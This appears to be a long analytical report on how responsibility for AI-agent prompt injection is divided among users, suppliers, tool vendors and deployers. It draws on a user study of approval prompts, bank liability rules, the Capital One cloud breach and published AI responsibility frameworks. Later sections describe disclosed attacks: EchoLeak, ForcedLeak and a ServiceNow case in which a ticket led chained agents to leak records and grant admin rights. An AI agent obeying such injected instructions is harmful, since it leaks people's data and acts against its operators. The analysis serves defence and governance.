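Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly about the trip or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another saw only the actions a model referred to them. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

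| How participants decided | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|
| On every action | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| On actions referred by a model | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Under their own rules | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Their approval rate may be higher partly because people who had chosen "never" did not see a prompt. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group. The rules group still blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions overall.

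Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Excluding the airport call lowers the approval rate among people who decided on every action from 40% to 32%. About a third still let the assistant read private messages, but this was a simulation and none of their real messages were at risk.

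The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user had requested. A supplier that refers doubtful actions to the user avoids blocking legitimate work but loses some of the protection its own check provided.

### Can consent make this fair?

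There is a reasonable case for leaving these decisions to users, who know what their files contain and what the assistant is worth to them. One person may connect a folder of recipes and another a folder of medical records, and a supplier that imposed the same limits on both would serve at least one of them badly. Anthropic says it designed Cowork so that users can adjust it to their own tolerance for risk. The teacher also benefits from letting the assistant answer her mail, since one that could only read it would save her little time.

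The teacher cannot see or test the hazard she accepts. Injected text may be invisible, and the risk depends on details that even experts have to measure. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model withstood every attack in the coding test, and the teacher has no practical way to tell which result is closer to her own setup.

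The user also can't judge her safety by how much in control she feels. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. Her friends are at risk too, because her mailbox contains messages they never agreed to let an assistant read.

A user's consent is more convincing when she can judge the risk. If the supplier clearly warns her that Claude may make mistakes when it deletes files, and she gives it her only copy of a manuscript, she has accepted a risk she could understand and avoid. But when the supplier warns her to look for signs of injection, it is asking her to accept a risk she probably cannot understand and avoid.

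### What banks pay for

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. In the mid-2000s, some American banks let customers choose a picture that would appear whenever they logged in. A missing picture was a sign that the site might be fake, but user studies found that people entered their passwords even when it didn't appear.

In the US, Regulation E has limited customers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments since 1979. A customer who reports a lost card within two business days of noticing the loss is generally liable for at most $50, and the bank bears the rest, even if she had written the PIN on the card. Her liability can rise if she reports the loss late.

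A British rule that took effect in October 2024 goes further, because it covers payments that fraudsters trick customers into making. Banks and other payment firms must reimburse most such victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, though not if the customer was vulnerable. These customers resemble a user who clicks "Allow" on a misleading prompt during an injection, and the rule does not make them bear the loss just because they approved the payment.

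In April 2026, American Express announced that it would start protecting eligible US cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error (*The next generation of commerce*). The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a record of the purchase the customer approved. If a customer approved one pair of walking boots and the agent bought four, she would first have to try to return the extra pairs. American Express could then refund the charge.

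The promise is limited. American Express may reject claims about subjective requests, such as for the "best" boots, and can change the terms at any time. The terms refer to agent error but not to injection, so a customer can't be sure they cover a hijacked agent. If an injection changed the order before she approved it, the purchase would match the record and she might get nothing. Fortune (2026) adds that few people shop with agents so far, which keeps the commitment cheap.

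All three arrangements leave losses with an institution that can do more than the customer to prevent them, which gives it a reason to improve its defences. German banks, for instance, introduced a separate device that shows the recipient and amount before the customer confirms a payment, so malware on her computer cannot secretly change them. An assistant's supplier could do something similar, because it controls the defaults, the safeguards and what appears on the approval screen.

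The comparison with bank refunds is weaker for stolen data, because nobody can make a leaked medical letter secret again and its loss has no obvious price. Full reimbursement might also make some users careless, which is presumably why the British rule keeps a deduction and an exception for gross negligence. A supplier could start by reimbursing losses that are easy to measure, such as money spent without a valid instruction, and put more effort into preventing leaks.

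### Assumptions about the user

A supplier's safety case will often assume something about the person at the screen. The sales firm's table of contracts, for example, assumed that the salesperson would reject any message that sent customer data to a stranger. Such assumptions need evidence just as a claim about the model does:

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The user refuses clearly dangerous actions | Dangerous requests planted in long sessions, with people like the product's real users | Anthropic's professional testers refused 13.6% |
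| The user notices that someone has hijacked the assistant | Staged injections, counting how many users stop them in time | In PromptArmor's demonstration, Cowork asked for no approval and the instructions were invisible |
| The user grants only the access a task needs | Records of the settings people choose | 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about shell commands |
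| The user can say what she wants | Tests of whether people state their task precisely enough to check an action against it | American Express relies on this, but may reject claims about vague requests |

A supplier that assumes approval prompts stop 90% of harmful actions expects one in ten to get through. If the prompts stop only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, more than eight in ten would get through, and the expected harm would be 8.6 times as high.

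A supplier can make its assumption more realistic by asking users for permission less often and showing them more useful information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user can reverse an action. A prompt to send an email could also show the recipient in plain words and whether the assistant has written to that address before. The supplier would have to repeat the test with the new prompt, because users may not read even a clearer one.

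Anthropic has largely stopped relying on users to approve each action. It made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. But Cowork's help page, like the Chrome extension's, still makes users responsible for the messages Claude sends and the purchases it makes. That may have legal effect, but it doesn't show that users can prevent the harm. Until a supplier has tested its own users, it should assume in its safety case that they approve everything, and check whether the teacher's tax letter would still stay in her mailbox.

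## Does the cloud's division of duties carry over to AI agents?

Cloud companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, spelled out which risks customers were responsible for before AI companies did. They publish a division of security duties called the shared responsibility model, and Microsoft has extended its version to AI. If that division also worked for agents, the sales firm could look up its duties in a published table instead of negotiating them with each supplier.

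### Where the cloud companies draw the line

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation software, which lets many customers share a physical computer without seeing each other's work. Customers protect what they put on that infrastructure.

The line moves with the type of service, as Google Cloud also explains:

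| What the customer rents | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine (infrastructure as a service) | Buildings, hardware, virtualisation | Operating system and its updates, applications, firewall settings, permissions, data |
| A place to run its own code (platform as a service) | All of that, plus the operating system | Its own code, permissions, data |
| A finished application, such as email (software as a service) | Nearly everything | Who has access, and what data goes in |

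Microsoft uses the same three types. It says customers are always responsible for their data, accounts, access management and endpoints (devices such as laptops).

For AI services, Microsoft takes responsibility for the infrastructure, model hosting and "platform-level safeguards". It leaves customers accountable for duties that include "mitigating prompt injection risks". An injection classifier that Microsoft runs could fall under either description, so customers cannot tell from this wording alone who is responsible for an attack that the classifier misses.

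### Inherited controls

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal use, documents the division of duties in detail. It works through long lists of security controls, and a customer responsibility matrix shows who handles each one. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) describes the matrix for cloud.gov, a government platform. The matrix marks each control as cloud.gov's, the customer's or shared, and shows which ones a customer can inherit.

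A customer that inherits a control relies on the provider's work and evidence for it. AWS's customers, for example, inherit the physical security of its data centres and can show AWS's compliance documents to their own auditors. Updating software is a shared control, because AWS updates its infrastructure and customers update their own systems.

Duties can be divided even within a single control. In the matrix that the mapping company Esri publishes for its online service, customers must follow their own policies on the login notice, but they inherit the next part of that control.

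FedRAMP requires an independent assessor to validate a provider's claim that customers can inherit a control. If customers can inherit it only under a specific use case, the provider must describe that use case and the assessor must check it. For shared controls, the assessor tests the provider's part. Agencies have to implement, document and test whatever the matrix leaves to them, so the scheme has the same weak point as the customer controls in a SOC 2 report.

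### The Capital One breach

In March 2019, an intruder stole data on more than 100 million Americans and about six million Canadians from Capital One, a bank that had moved many of its systems to AWS. According to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*, the data included the Social Security numbers of roughly 144,700 customers or applicants.

Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains the method, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the investigation. Capital One had misconfigured an open-source firewall called ModSecurity, which let the intruder trick it into relaying requests to AWS's metadata service. That service gives each rented machine information about itself, including temporary credentials for anything its owner allows it to do. Only software on the machine can reach the service, and the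 firewall ran on the machine. The technique, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), made the firewall a confused deputy, the kind of program to which David C compares a language model.

AWS denied responsibility, telling Newsweek that it had "functioned as designed" (quoted in Ramel, 2019). CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the firewall's settings and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", both of which Capital One was responsible for setting.

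Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They wrote that Google had built in protection against SSRF in 2013 and Microsoft had done so in 2017. Their letter, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, concludes that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft. AWS called the letter baseless and said the intruder could have used other methods.

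GeekWire quotes Wyden's earlier, more general argument that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask about the underlying technology. The intruder's trial gave this some support. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, she had built a tool to scan AWS for misconfigured accounts and used those accounts to download data from more than 30 organisations.

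### What the regulators decided

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) said that the bank had failed to assess the risks before moving major systems to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) says that the bank's internal auditors also missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board did not hold managers to account for some of those the auditors found. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

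The Federal Reserve (2020) also ordered the bank's parent company to improve its risk management, and ended that order in July 2023. The OCC has lifted its order too.

The OCC's findings concern only the bank, so they don't settle whether AWS was also at fault. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reports that in September 2020 a federal court rejected most of Amazon's and Capital One's arguments for dismissing a consumer lawsuit. The ruling did not decide whether Amazon was at fault, but AWS's published division of duties had not been enough to get the claims against Amazon dismissed. Capital One later settled customer lawsuits for $190 million.

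AWS changed the metadata service later in 2019. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes a second version in which software must first send a PUT request, which misconfigured firewalls very rarely pass on. The service replies with a secret token that the software must include in every later request. AWS said this would stop "the vast majority" of SSRF flaws from exposing credentials.

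AWS still called the old version "fully secure" and left both versions on by default. It did not announce until 2023 that new types of machine would support only the second version, and InfoQ (2023) notes that customers could still enable the first. Capital One made the mistake, but AWS was able to make the same mistake much less dangerous for all its customers. The shared responsibility model has no rule for when a provider should do that.

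### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud argues that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security. It says that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, and that customers struggle to keep up because each service has its own settings and providers keep changing them. Many customers also combine several types of service and have to work out how the controls interact. When something goes wrong, it is often unclear which duties were the provider's and which were the customer's. Godfrey, interviewed in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, similarly argues that rigid boundaries can lead to security gaps.

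Google calls its alternative shared fate. It offers secure default settings and "blueprints", ready-made configurations that customers can deploy as code. Google's security teams maintain many of these, and outside testers attest to them. Customers can also share data about their security with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to get a cyber insurance quote.

The programme offers less than its name suggests. The customer buys the insurance policy and an insurer bears the covered losses, so a breach still costs Google much less than it costs the customer. The defaults and blueprints are more valuable than the insurance because they reduce the number of decisions a customer can get wrong.

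### A boundary compared with a success rate

AWS's virtualisation layer should keep customers' machines isolated from each other, whatever programs they run. If an attacker breaks through, AWS has to fix the flaw, and the fix restores the boundary for every customer. A customer can misconfigure its own machine without weakening that layer.

By contrast, the sales firm can weaken its model's resistance to injection without changing the model. The 2% in its contract holds only under the provider's test conditions, and a new tool or a reworded prompt could change it. If a provider marked "resistance to injection" as inherited, most customers would be relying on a number that nobody had measured for their agents.

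Cloud customers accept some promises stated as percentages, notably for uptime. They can usually tell when a service is down, but they may never notice a successful prompt injection.

A success rate creates another problem for a scheme that assigns duties. Suppose 10,000 firms have the same contract as the sales firm, and all of them and their suppliers do everything it requires. At ten hostile emails a year each, the expected number of harmful events is

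10,000 × 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1,000

a year. Capital One's investigators could point to a wrong setting. In these thousand cases, they might find every setting correct and nobody in breach of a duty. Both columns of the matrix would be complete, and neither would contain the loss.

The cloud's division of duties fits the fixed limits around the AI model much better. A rule that blocks mail to unapproved addresses either works or has a flaw that someone can find and repair. The firm can set the rule and test it, much as Capital One could have restricted what its firewall's credentials could reach.

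### The connector has no column

AWS's model has two parties, AWS and the customer, and the customer is responsible for anything it installs on a rented machine. Capital One was therefore responsible for ModSecurity, although other people had written it. The same rule would make the sales firm responsible for its connector.

This arrangement is simple and gives the firm a reason to choose vendors carefully. But if the vendor of a hosted connector rewords a tool description, the firm has broken its side of the arrangement without doing anything. A useful matrix needs a column for each tool vendor and a rule about who tells whom about changes.

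Buying a finished product also shifts less responsibility to the provider than it does in the cloud. Cloud customers who buy a finished application leave most of the security work to the provider. Users of a finished browser agent leave the model, the harness and the safeguards to the provider, but Anthropic and Google still make them responsible for what the agent does.

### When the data is the attack

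Cloud companies leave responsibility for data to the customer because the customer knows what is confidential and who should see it. In a prompt injection, the data also carries the attack. The stranger's email counts as the sales firm's data as soon as it arrives, but it does its damage by changing how the provider's model behaves. It passes through the mail server, the harness and the API as ordinary text, and none of them has to malfunction for the attack to work.

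AWS could protect its metadata service because relayed requests differed in form from genuine ones. Firewalls rarely pass on PUT requests, and many proxies add a header that identifies the original caller, so the new service does not issue tokens for requests with that header. A model provider has no equally reliable signal, since a hostile sentence can look exactly like a harmless one.

### What the firm can still borrow

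The sales firm could adapt a FedRAMP matrix by adding the vendor and stating when it can rely on each piece of evidence. Its matrix might look like this, with invented entries:

| Subject | Responsible | What the firm can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the provider's data centres | Provider | All the evidence |
| Keeping the firm's text apart from other customers' | Provider | All the evidence |
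| The injection classifier | Provider runs it; firm keeps it on | Test results for that version, while it is on |
| The model's resistance to injection | Provider tests the model; firm tests its own agent | Results for an agent like the one tested |
| Tool descriptions | Vendor; firm approves changes | The vendor's review, while the hash matches |
| The assistant's permissions | Firm | Nothing |
| The harm that remains | A named director of the firm | Nothing |

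The last row follows from the OCC's order, which required Capital One to list its controls, test them against the list, and either fix each gap or formally accept the risk. If a director has to sign to accept 0.1 harmful events a year, someone will have seen the number and had the chance to switch the assistant off, although the signature itself doesn't prevent any of those events.

Blueprints could make the row on the model's resistance more useful. A provider could publish a complete email assistant, with fixed instructions, tools and permissions, and have an outside assessor attack it. That would be a use case in FedRAMP's sense, and firms that deployed the assistant unchanged could inherit the result until the test expired. The result would no longer apply to the sales firm once it added its own connector, and the firm would have to test the new combination itself.

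## What do the AI responsibility matrices say about prompt injection?

The sales firm could base its matrix on one of several published frameworks that divide responsibility for AI systems. The most detailed on prompt injection is the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Staff of Cisco, Intel and Meta were among its contributors, and people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed it.

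### Five layers and one accountable party

The coalition divides an AI system into five layers and names the accountable parties for each:

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, regulation, staff training | End user or organisation |
| Information | The data the system uses, and who may use it | End user or organisation; model provider |
| Application | The product built on the model, with its tools | Application developer; agentic provider |
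| Platform | The services that host and run models | Cloud or platform provider; model provider |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

An agentic provider supplies the software that others use to build and run agents. The coalition's main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per component". Three of the layers have two accountable parties, but this need not break the rule, because a layer contains several components.

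The coalition's own example resembles the theft at the sales firm. An injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The coalition splits accountability four ways:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections such as keeping customers' processes apart.
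- The application developer answers for guardrails, input validation and limits on data access.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having incident procedures.

According to the coalition, people can then stop asking whose fault the leak was and ask which layer's controls failed.

In the sales firm example, two companies fill the roles of all four parties. The firm built and runs the assistant, and its model provider also runs the platform. The example doesn't include the connector's vendor, although the records came through its connector.

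It may also be hard to say which controls failed, since a model that obeys one hostile instruction may still be within the 2% susceptibility its provider promised. The coalition sets no level at which a model's susceptibility counts as a failure. It leaves the consequences to contracts and regulation, so a provider could be "accountable" for a theft and owe the firm only an accurate description of the weakness.

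### Where a stranger's email belongs

A second table in the framework assigns the different kinds of text that reach a model. It depends on what the customer has bought:

| Text | Rented infrastructure | Platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
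| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The stranger's email could go in either of two rows. If it counts as user input, the firm is accountable whatever it has bought. If it counts as a retrieved document, accountability is shared when the firm has bought a platform and passes to the developer when it has bought a finished application. The rows don't distinguish text written by outsiders from other text, which is the distinction that matters most for prompt injection.

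Labeling the component "shared" also conflicts with the rule of one accountable party. The firm could follow the rule by splitting the component. It might be accountable for which emails reach the assistant, while the platform provider is accountable for marking them as untrusted. The coalition describes its framework as a manual for splitting components in this way. But the email is only safe to process if both parts work together, and the split doesn't establish who checks that they do.

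The connector's tool descriptions have no clear owner either. They might belong with the prompts for tool calls, for which the agentic provider is accountable on a platform, or under "AI Plugins & Data Connections", for which another table makes the application developer accountable. The tool vendor writes the descriptions, but none of the coalition's component tables has a column for tool vendors. The closest of the coalition's eight roles is the data provider, whose duties concern the quality, origin, privacy and classification of data.

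The Coalition for Secure AI refers readers to its earlier paper on MCP security for threats such as tool poisoning, and advises them to check the framework's assignments against it. A firm that did so would find that the column is missing and would have to add it.

### How a setting can move accountability

Accountability for an agent also depends on how independently it works. The coalition defines six levels of autonomy, from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its decisions afterwards. At levels 2 and 3, a person approves plans or actively supervises, and the application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider shares that accountability with the developer.

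If the firm had built its assistant on another company's agent platform, it could move the assistant from level 2 to level 4 by switching off approvals. The platform's supplier would then share accountability for the assistant's behaviour, perhaps without knowing about the change. The coalition tells organisations to put its responsibility matrices into their vendor contracts. At level 5, it adds clauses in which the agentic provider accepts accountability for the outcomes of decisions that cross domains. A supplier would be wise to add a clause requiring customers to give notice before they change the level.

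The framework's matrix of cloud service types is even harder to apply. For an application on rented infrastructure, the customer's entry is "customer-owned", which the legend defines as full accountability with no default controls from the provider. The provider's entry for the same layer is "provider-managed", which means that the provider owns and operates it and the customer inherits the controls. The provider has this entry for all five layers and every type of service. The coalition probably means that each party manages its own share, but the legend's definitions make both the customer and the provider full owners of the application layer.

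The component tables also put end users and organisations in a single column, although the framework's list of roles separates the people who use AI from those who govern it. The salesperson and the firm are therefore one party, and the retired teacher with the walking-club connector would be in the same column as a bank. As a user of a finished application, she would be responsible for data governance, privacy policies and data classification.

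### Evidence that someone has the job

The coalition also lists the minimum evidence to request from suppliers. A model provider should supply model cards, red-team results, documentation of its training data, bias evaluations and a list of software components. A platform provider should supply a SOC 2 report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. An agentic provider should supply a SOC 2 report and documents on how its agents behave and how people can override them. The list has no row for tool vendors, so the firm could follow it completely without asking for the connector's tool descriptions.

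Requirements become stricter as agents become more autonomous. At level 2, the firm would need evidence that its approval process works, along with quarterly tests of the override. At levels 4 and 5, organisations should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment, and at level 5 they should also attack the agent's decision boundaries at least quarterly. The coalition lists red-team tests of the application and of the AI system, but it doesn't say who should run them, and they cover only "known" attacks. Such tests may prove little, because the near-zero results did not hold once Anthropic's red-teamers wrote new attacks.

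The coalition says this evidence is meant to demonstrate that someone has assigned accountability. A complete file could therefore show that every part of the assistant has an owner without showing that the assistant is acceptably safe.

### A control for injection, and a gap in a certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, assigns owners to individual controls rather than to layers. The current version of its matrix has 247 control objectives (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) sets out five roles: model provider, application provider, cloud provider, AI customer and "orchestrated service provider", a company whose platform integrates and governs models. Model providers own some controls, and several parties share others (Resilient Cyber, *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*).

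The matrix covers prompt injection in two places. It is one of the threats in the Model Security domain, which suggests work for the model provider. It also has its own control, AIS-15. The prefix marks this as an application security control, which suggests work for whoever builds the assistant. Both placements make sense, because training a model and limiting an application are different defences.

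Bregkou counts AIS-15 among seven AI-specific controls that go beyond the Q2 2026 version of AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The alliance has an interest in finding gaps in other schemes, but a buyer should still ask what an AIUC-1 certificate covers before relying on it as evidence about prompt injection.

Tool vendors have no separate role here either, but the alliance makes application providers accountable for controls in any service they develop and offer. A connector's vendor could fall under that definition, at least for its own code. Another control calls for a service bill of materials, which should at least list the connector. Suppliers can assess themselves with a 320-question questionnaire or have a third party audit them.

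### Layers without owners

Anthropic published a simpler account in April 2026. It divides an agent into four layers, which are the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The environment includes the product the agent runs in and the systems it can reach. A weakness in any layer can let an attacker exploit even a well-trained model. Anthropic says its own measures include training models to recognise injections and monitoring traffic for attacks, and it encourages customers to think carefully about tools, data and permissions. But it does not make any party responsible for a particular layer, and says that security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

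Others have inferred from this who is responsible for each layer. In *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, Pik (2026) makes the provider responsible for the model and the deploying organisation responsible for the other three layers. He tells deployers who have approved a tool, "You own the risk." Pik co-founded a company that sells protection for those three layers. His division also does not fit every product. For example, Anthropic writes the harness for Claude Cowork, so a firm that uses Cowork controls only part of that layer.

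Pik describes a team that found 14 MCP servers connected to its agents. Three had changed in the previous week without anyone reviewing the updates, and one had gained a new capability since its approval. He does not identify the team, so the story is weak evidence of how common such unreviewed changes are, but it shows what a deployer takes on under his division of responsibility.

The Frontier Model Forum says five groups share responsibility: developers, deployers, users, tooling and harness providers, and third parties such as websites. It makes developers responsible for continued work on defences against injection, and gives deployers duties such as restricting access, monitoring behaviour and validating inputs. It defines tooling providers but assigns them no duties. The forum also advises against relying on detection alone.

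### The missing American overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually give deployers more specific guidance. Its planned control overlays are "fully-specified sets" of security controls adapted from its general catalogue to particular uses of AI. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, according to Digital Health Insights, expected to release a first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October.

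A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases. The page's title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Besides the concept paper, NIST had released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which would not help the sales firm.

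On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for responding to agent incidents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action that follows an injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The theft of the customer list would therefore fall outside the main definition, though it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A response team might not know which kind of incident it was facing until someone found the hidden text in the email, so the firm should have one team handle both.

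### The sales assistant in five frameworks

The table applies the frameworks to the sales assistant. If a framework gives only a general rule, its entry shows what that rule would imply. Microsoft's column follows the company's division of cloud and AI duties, which leaves customers accountable for mitigating injection risks.

| Subject | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Microsoft | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
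|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's susceptibility | Model provider | Part of the Model Security domain | Customer mitigates the risk | Anthropic trains its own models to resist | Developer of the model |
| Tool descriptions | Application developer or agentic provider | No separate role for the vendor | Customer, under the same duty | A layer with no owner | Vendor named, but no duty |
| Retrieved content | Shared on a platform | Injection control AIS-15 | Customer, as its data | No owner | Deployer validates inputs |
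| Permissions | Organisation | AI customer, within its own organisation | Customer | Customer chooses | Deployer and user |
| Detection | No single owner | Depends on the control | Unclear: platform safeguards or customer's mitigation | Anthropic monitors its traffic | Deployer monitors; developers may add classifiers |
| The whole assistant | No owner named | No separate role | Customer, by implication | Every party | Shared |

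NIST has no column because it has not published an overlay for agents. AWS has a scoping matrix for agents, but the Coalition for Secure AI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI.

The frameworks agree most on permissions, which they assign mainly to the deployer, because only the deployer knows what the assistant is for. They differ on the model, where the coalition holds the provider accountable for susceptibility, while Microsoft's wording makes the customer responsible for mitigation. A firm that bought a model through Microsoft could read both statements and still not know who should act if a new version turned out to be more vulnerable.

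The coalition does not fully settle who should detect prompt injection. It makes model providers accountable for content filtering and gives the companies that serve models the job of monitoring outputs. It also supplies sample prompts for people who want an AI system to apply the framework to their own case. One describes an injection that exposed customers' data and includes the question "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?", but the coalition does not print an answer.

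### Why owners of the parts do not own the whole

Suppose the firm fills every gap in the table. The vendor accepts responsibility for its tool descriptions, the provider accepts responsibility for detection, and each remaining component has one named owner. After the theft, the firm also stops the assistant from reading emails from strangers in any session with access to the customer database.

Then the marketing department adds a tool that reads competitors' websites, and the assistant can use it in those sessions. The tool's vendor can show that it works as described, and the person in charge of permissions can show that it has read-only access to public pages. The database, the mail tool and the model have not changed. Every owner can truthfully report that nothing is wrong with their component, but a stranger's text can once again reach an assistant that holds the customer list and can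 send mail.

The danger lies in the combination, which is not a component and so has no row. Adding rows cannot keep up, because combinations multiply faster than parts. With n tools there are

n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three

and the lethal trifecta can be spread over three tools. An agent with ten tools has ten rows in a component table, but 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh tool adds one row, ten pairs and 45 groups of three. Nobody needs to examine each group separately, since one person could mark which tools read untrusted text, reach private data or send things out. But that person has to look at all the tools together, and a component's owner has no reason to.

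The Frontier Model Forum recommends that security guidance for each party follow the layers that party directly controls. This is sensible for individual layers, since it would be pointless to make a connector's vendor answer for a model's training. But it leaves nobody responsible for the sales assistant as a whole, because no single company controls every layer.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has the same difficulty with a second example, a procurement agent that negotiates contracts for a financial firm. It makes the platform provider responsible for the software that coordinates the agent, the developer for the agent's guardrails, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding when a person steps in. It doesn't say who is responsible if the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, only that the firm should have settled this before deployment.

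The coalition's framework can fairly be read as making the deploying organisation responsible for the whole. The organisation's governance staff must keep a register of AI risks, with an owner and a deadline for each, and assign accountability across all the layers. The coalition also presents the framework as a complement to risk management standards, not a replacement for them. The firm could enter "an injection makes the assistant leak customer records" in its register, but the coalition does not require an entry for the combination, or evidence that anyone has tested it.

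The coalition's rule of one accountable party would work better if it also treated "the assistant as deployed" as a component. At the sales firm, the assistant's owner would have to be someone inside the firm, such as the director who accepts the remaining harm. The director could not retrain the model or rewrite the connector, and so could not reasonably be expected to promise that no injection will succeed. But the director could get change notices from the suppliers, order test attacks on the complete assistant and switch it off if the results were bad. Marketing would then need the director's approval before connecting its website reader.

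## Who was held responsible after real attacks and disclosed flaws?

Since 2025, researchers have demonstrated injection attacks on several well-known products, and the companies behind them have had to decide whether fixing the flaws was their job. Some changed the product, while others called the behaviour intended or told customers to use it differently. Outsiders are known to have exploited only one of the flaws described below, the one in the coding tool Cline.

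### Two flaws the vendors repaired

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's email and documents. In 2025, the research group Aim Labs found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that let an attacker make Copilot disclose confidential data by sending one email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June.

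Microsoft controlled both the assistant and the defences that failed. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and then bypassed the filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. Microsoft accepted the flaw as its own. It described the flaw as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" and thanked Aim Labs, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw and users did not need to do anything.

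Salesforce fixed a similar flaw in Agentforce, its platform for building sales and customer service agents. Researchers at Noma Security submitted hostile instructions through Web-to-Lead, a form that potential customers fill in on a company's website. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent collected customer data and sent it out in a request for an image.

Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to Nudge Security. A domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses had expired, and SecurityWeek explains that an attacker could have registered it and received the data there. Within six weeks, Salesforce had recovered the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

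The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma blamed the leak partly on the model's inability to tell data from instructions. After Salesforce's fix, an agent may still obey a stranger's instruction, but it can no longer send the result to an unknown address.

Dataconomy (2025) reports that the repair also required customers to update the trusted list with any outside addresses their agents needed, such as that of an online feedback form. A customer who lists a service where anyone can create a form might give an attacker a new way to send data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advised customers to search their existing enquiries for suspicious instructions, since an attacker could have submitted some before the repair.

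### The defaults ServiceNow kept

ServiceNow's software handles requests such as IT support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can recruit each other when one cannot finish a task alone. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found three default settings that made this risky. The available models supported recruitment, agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to the others.

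In Costello's demonstration, a user with few privileges put instructions in a support ticket. An administrator later asked an agent to process the ticket. That agent could only read and categorise tickets, but it called a second agent that could edit records, and together they copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. The agents had the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, he got agents to give administrator rights to a malicious user and to email records outside the company.

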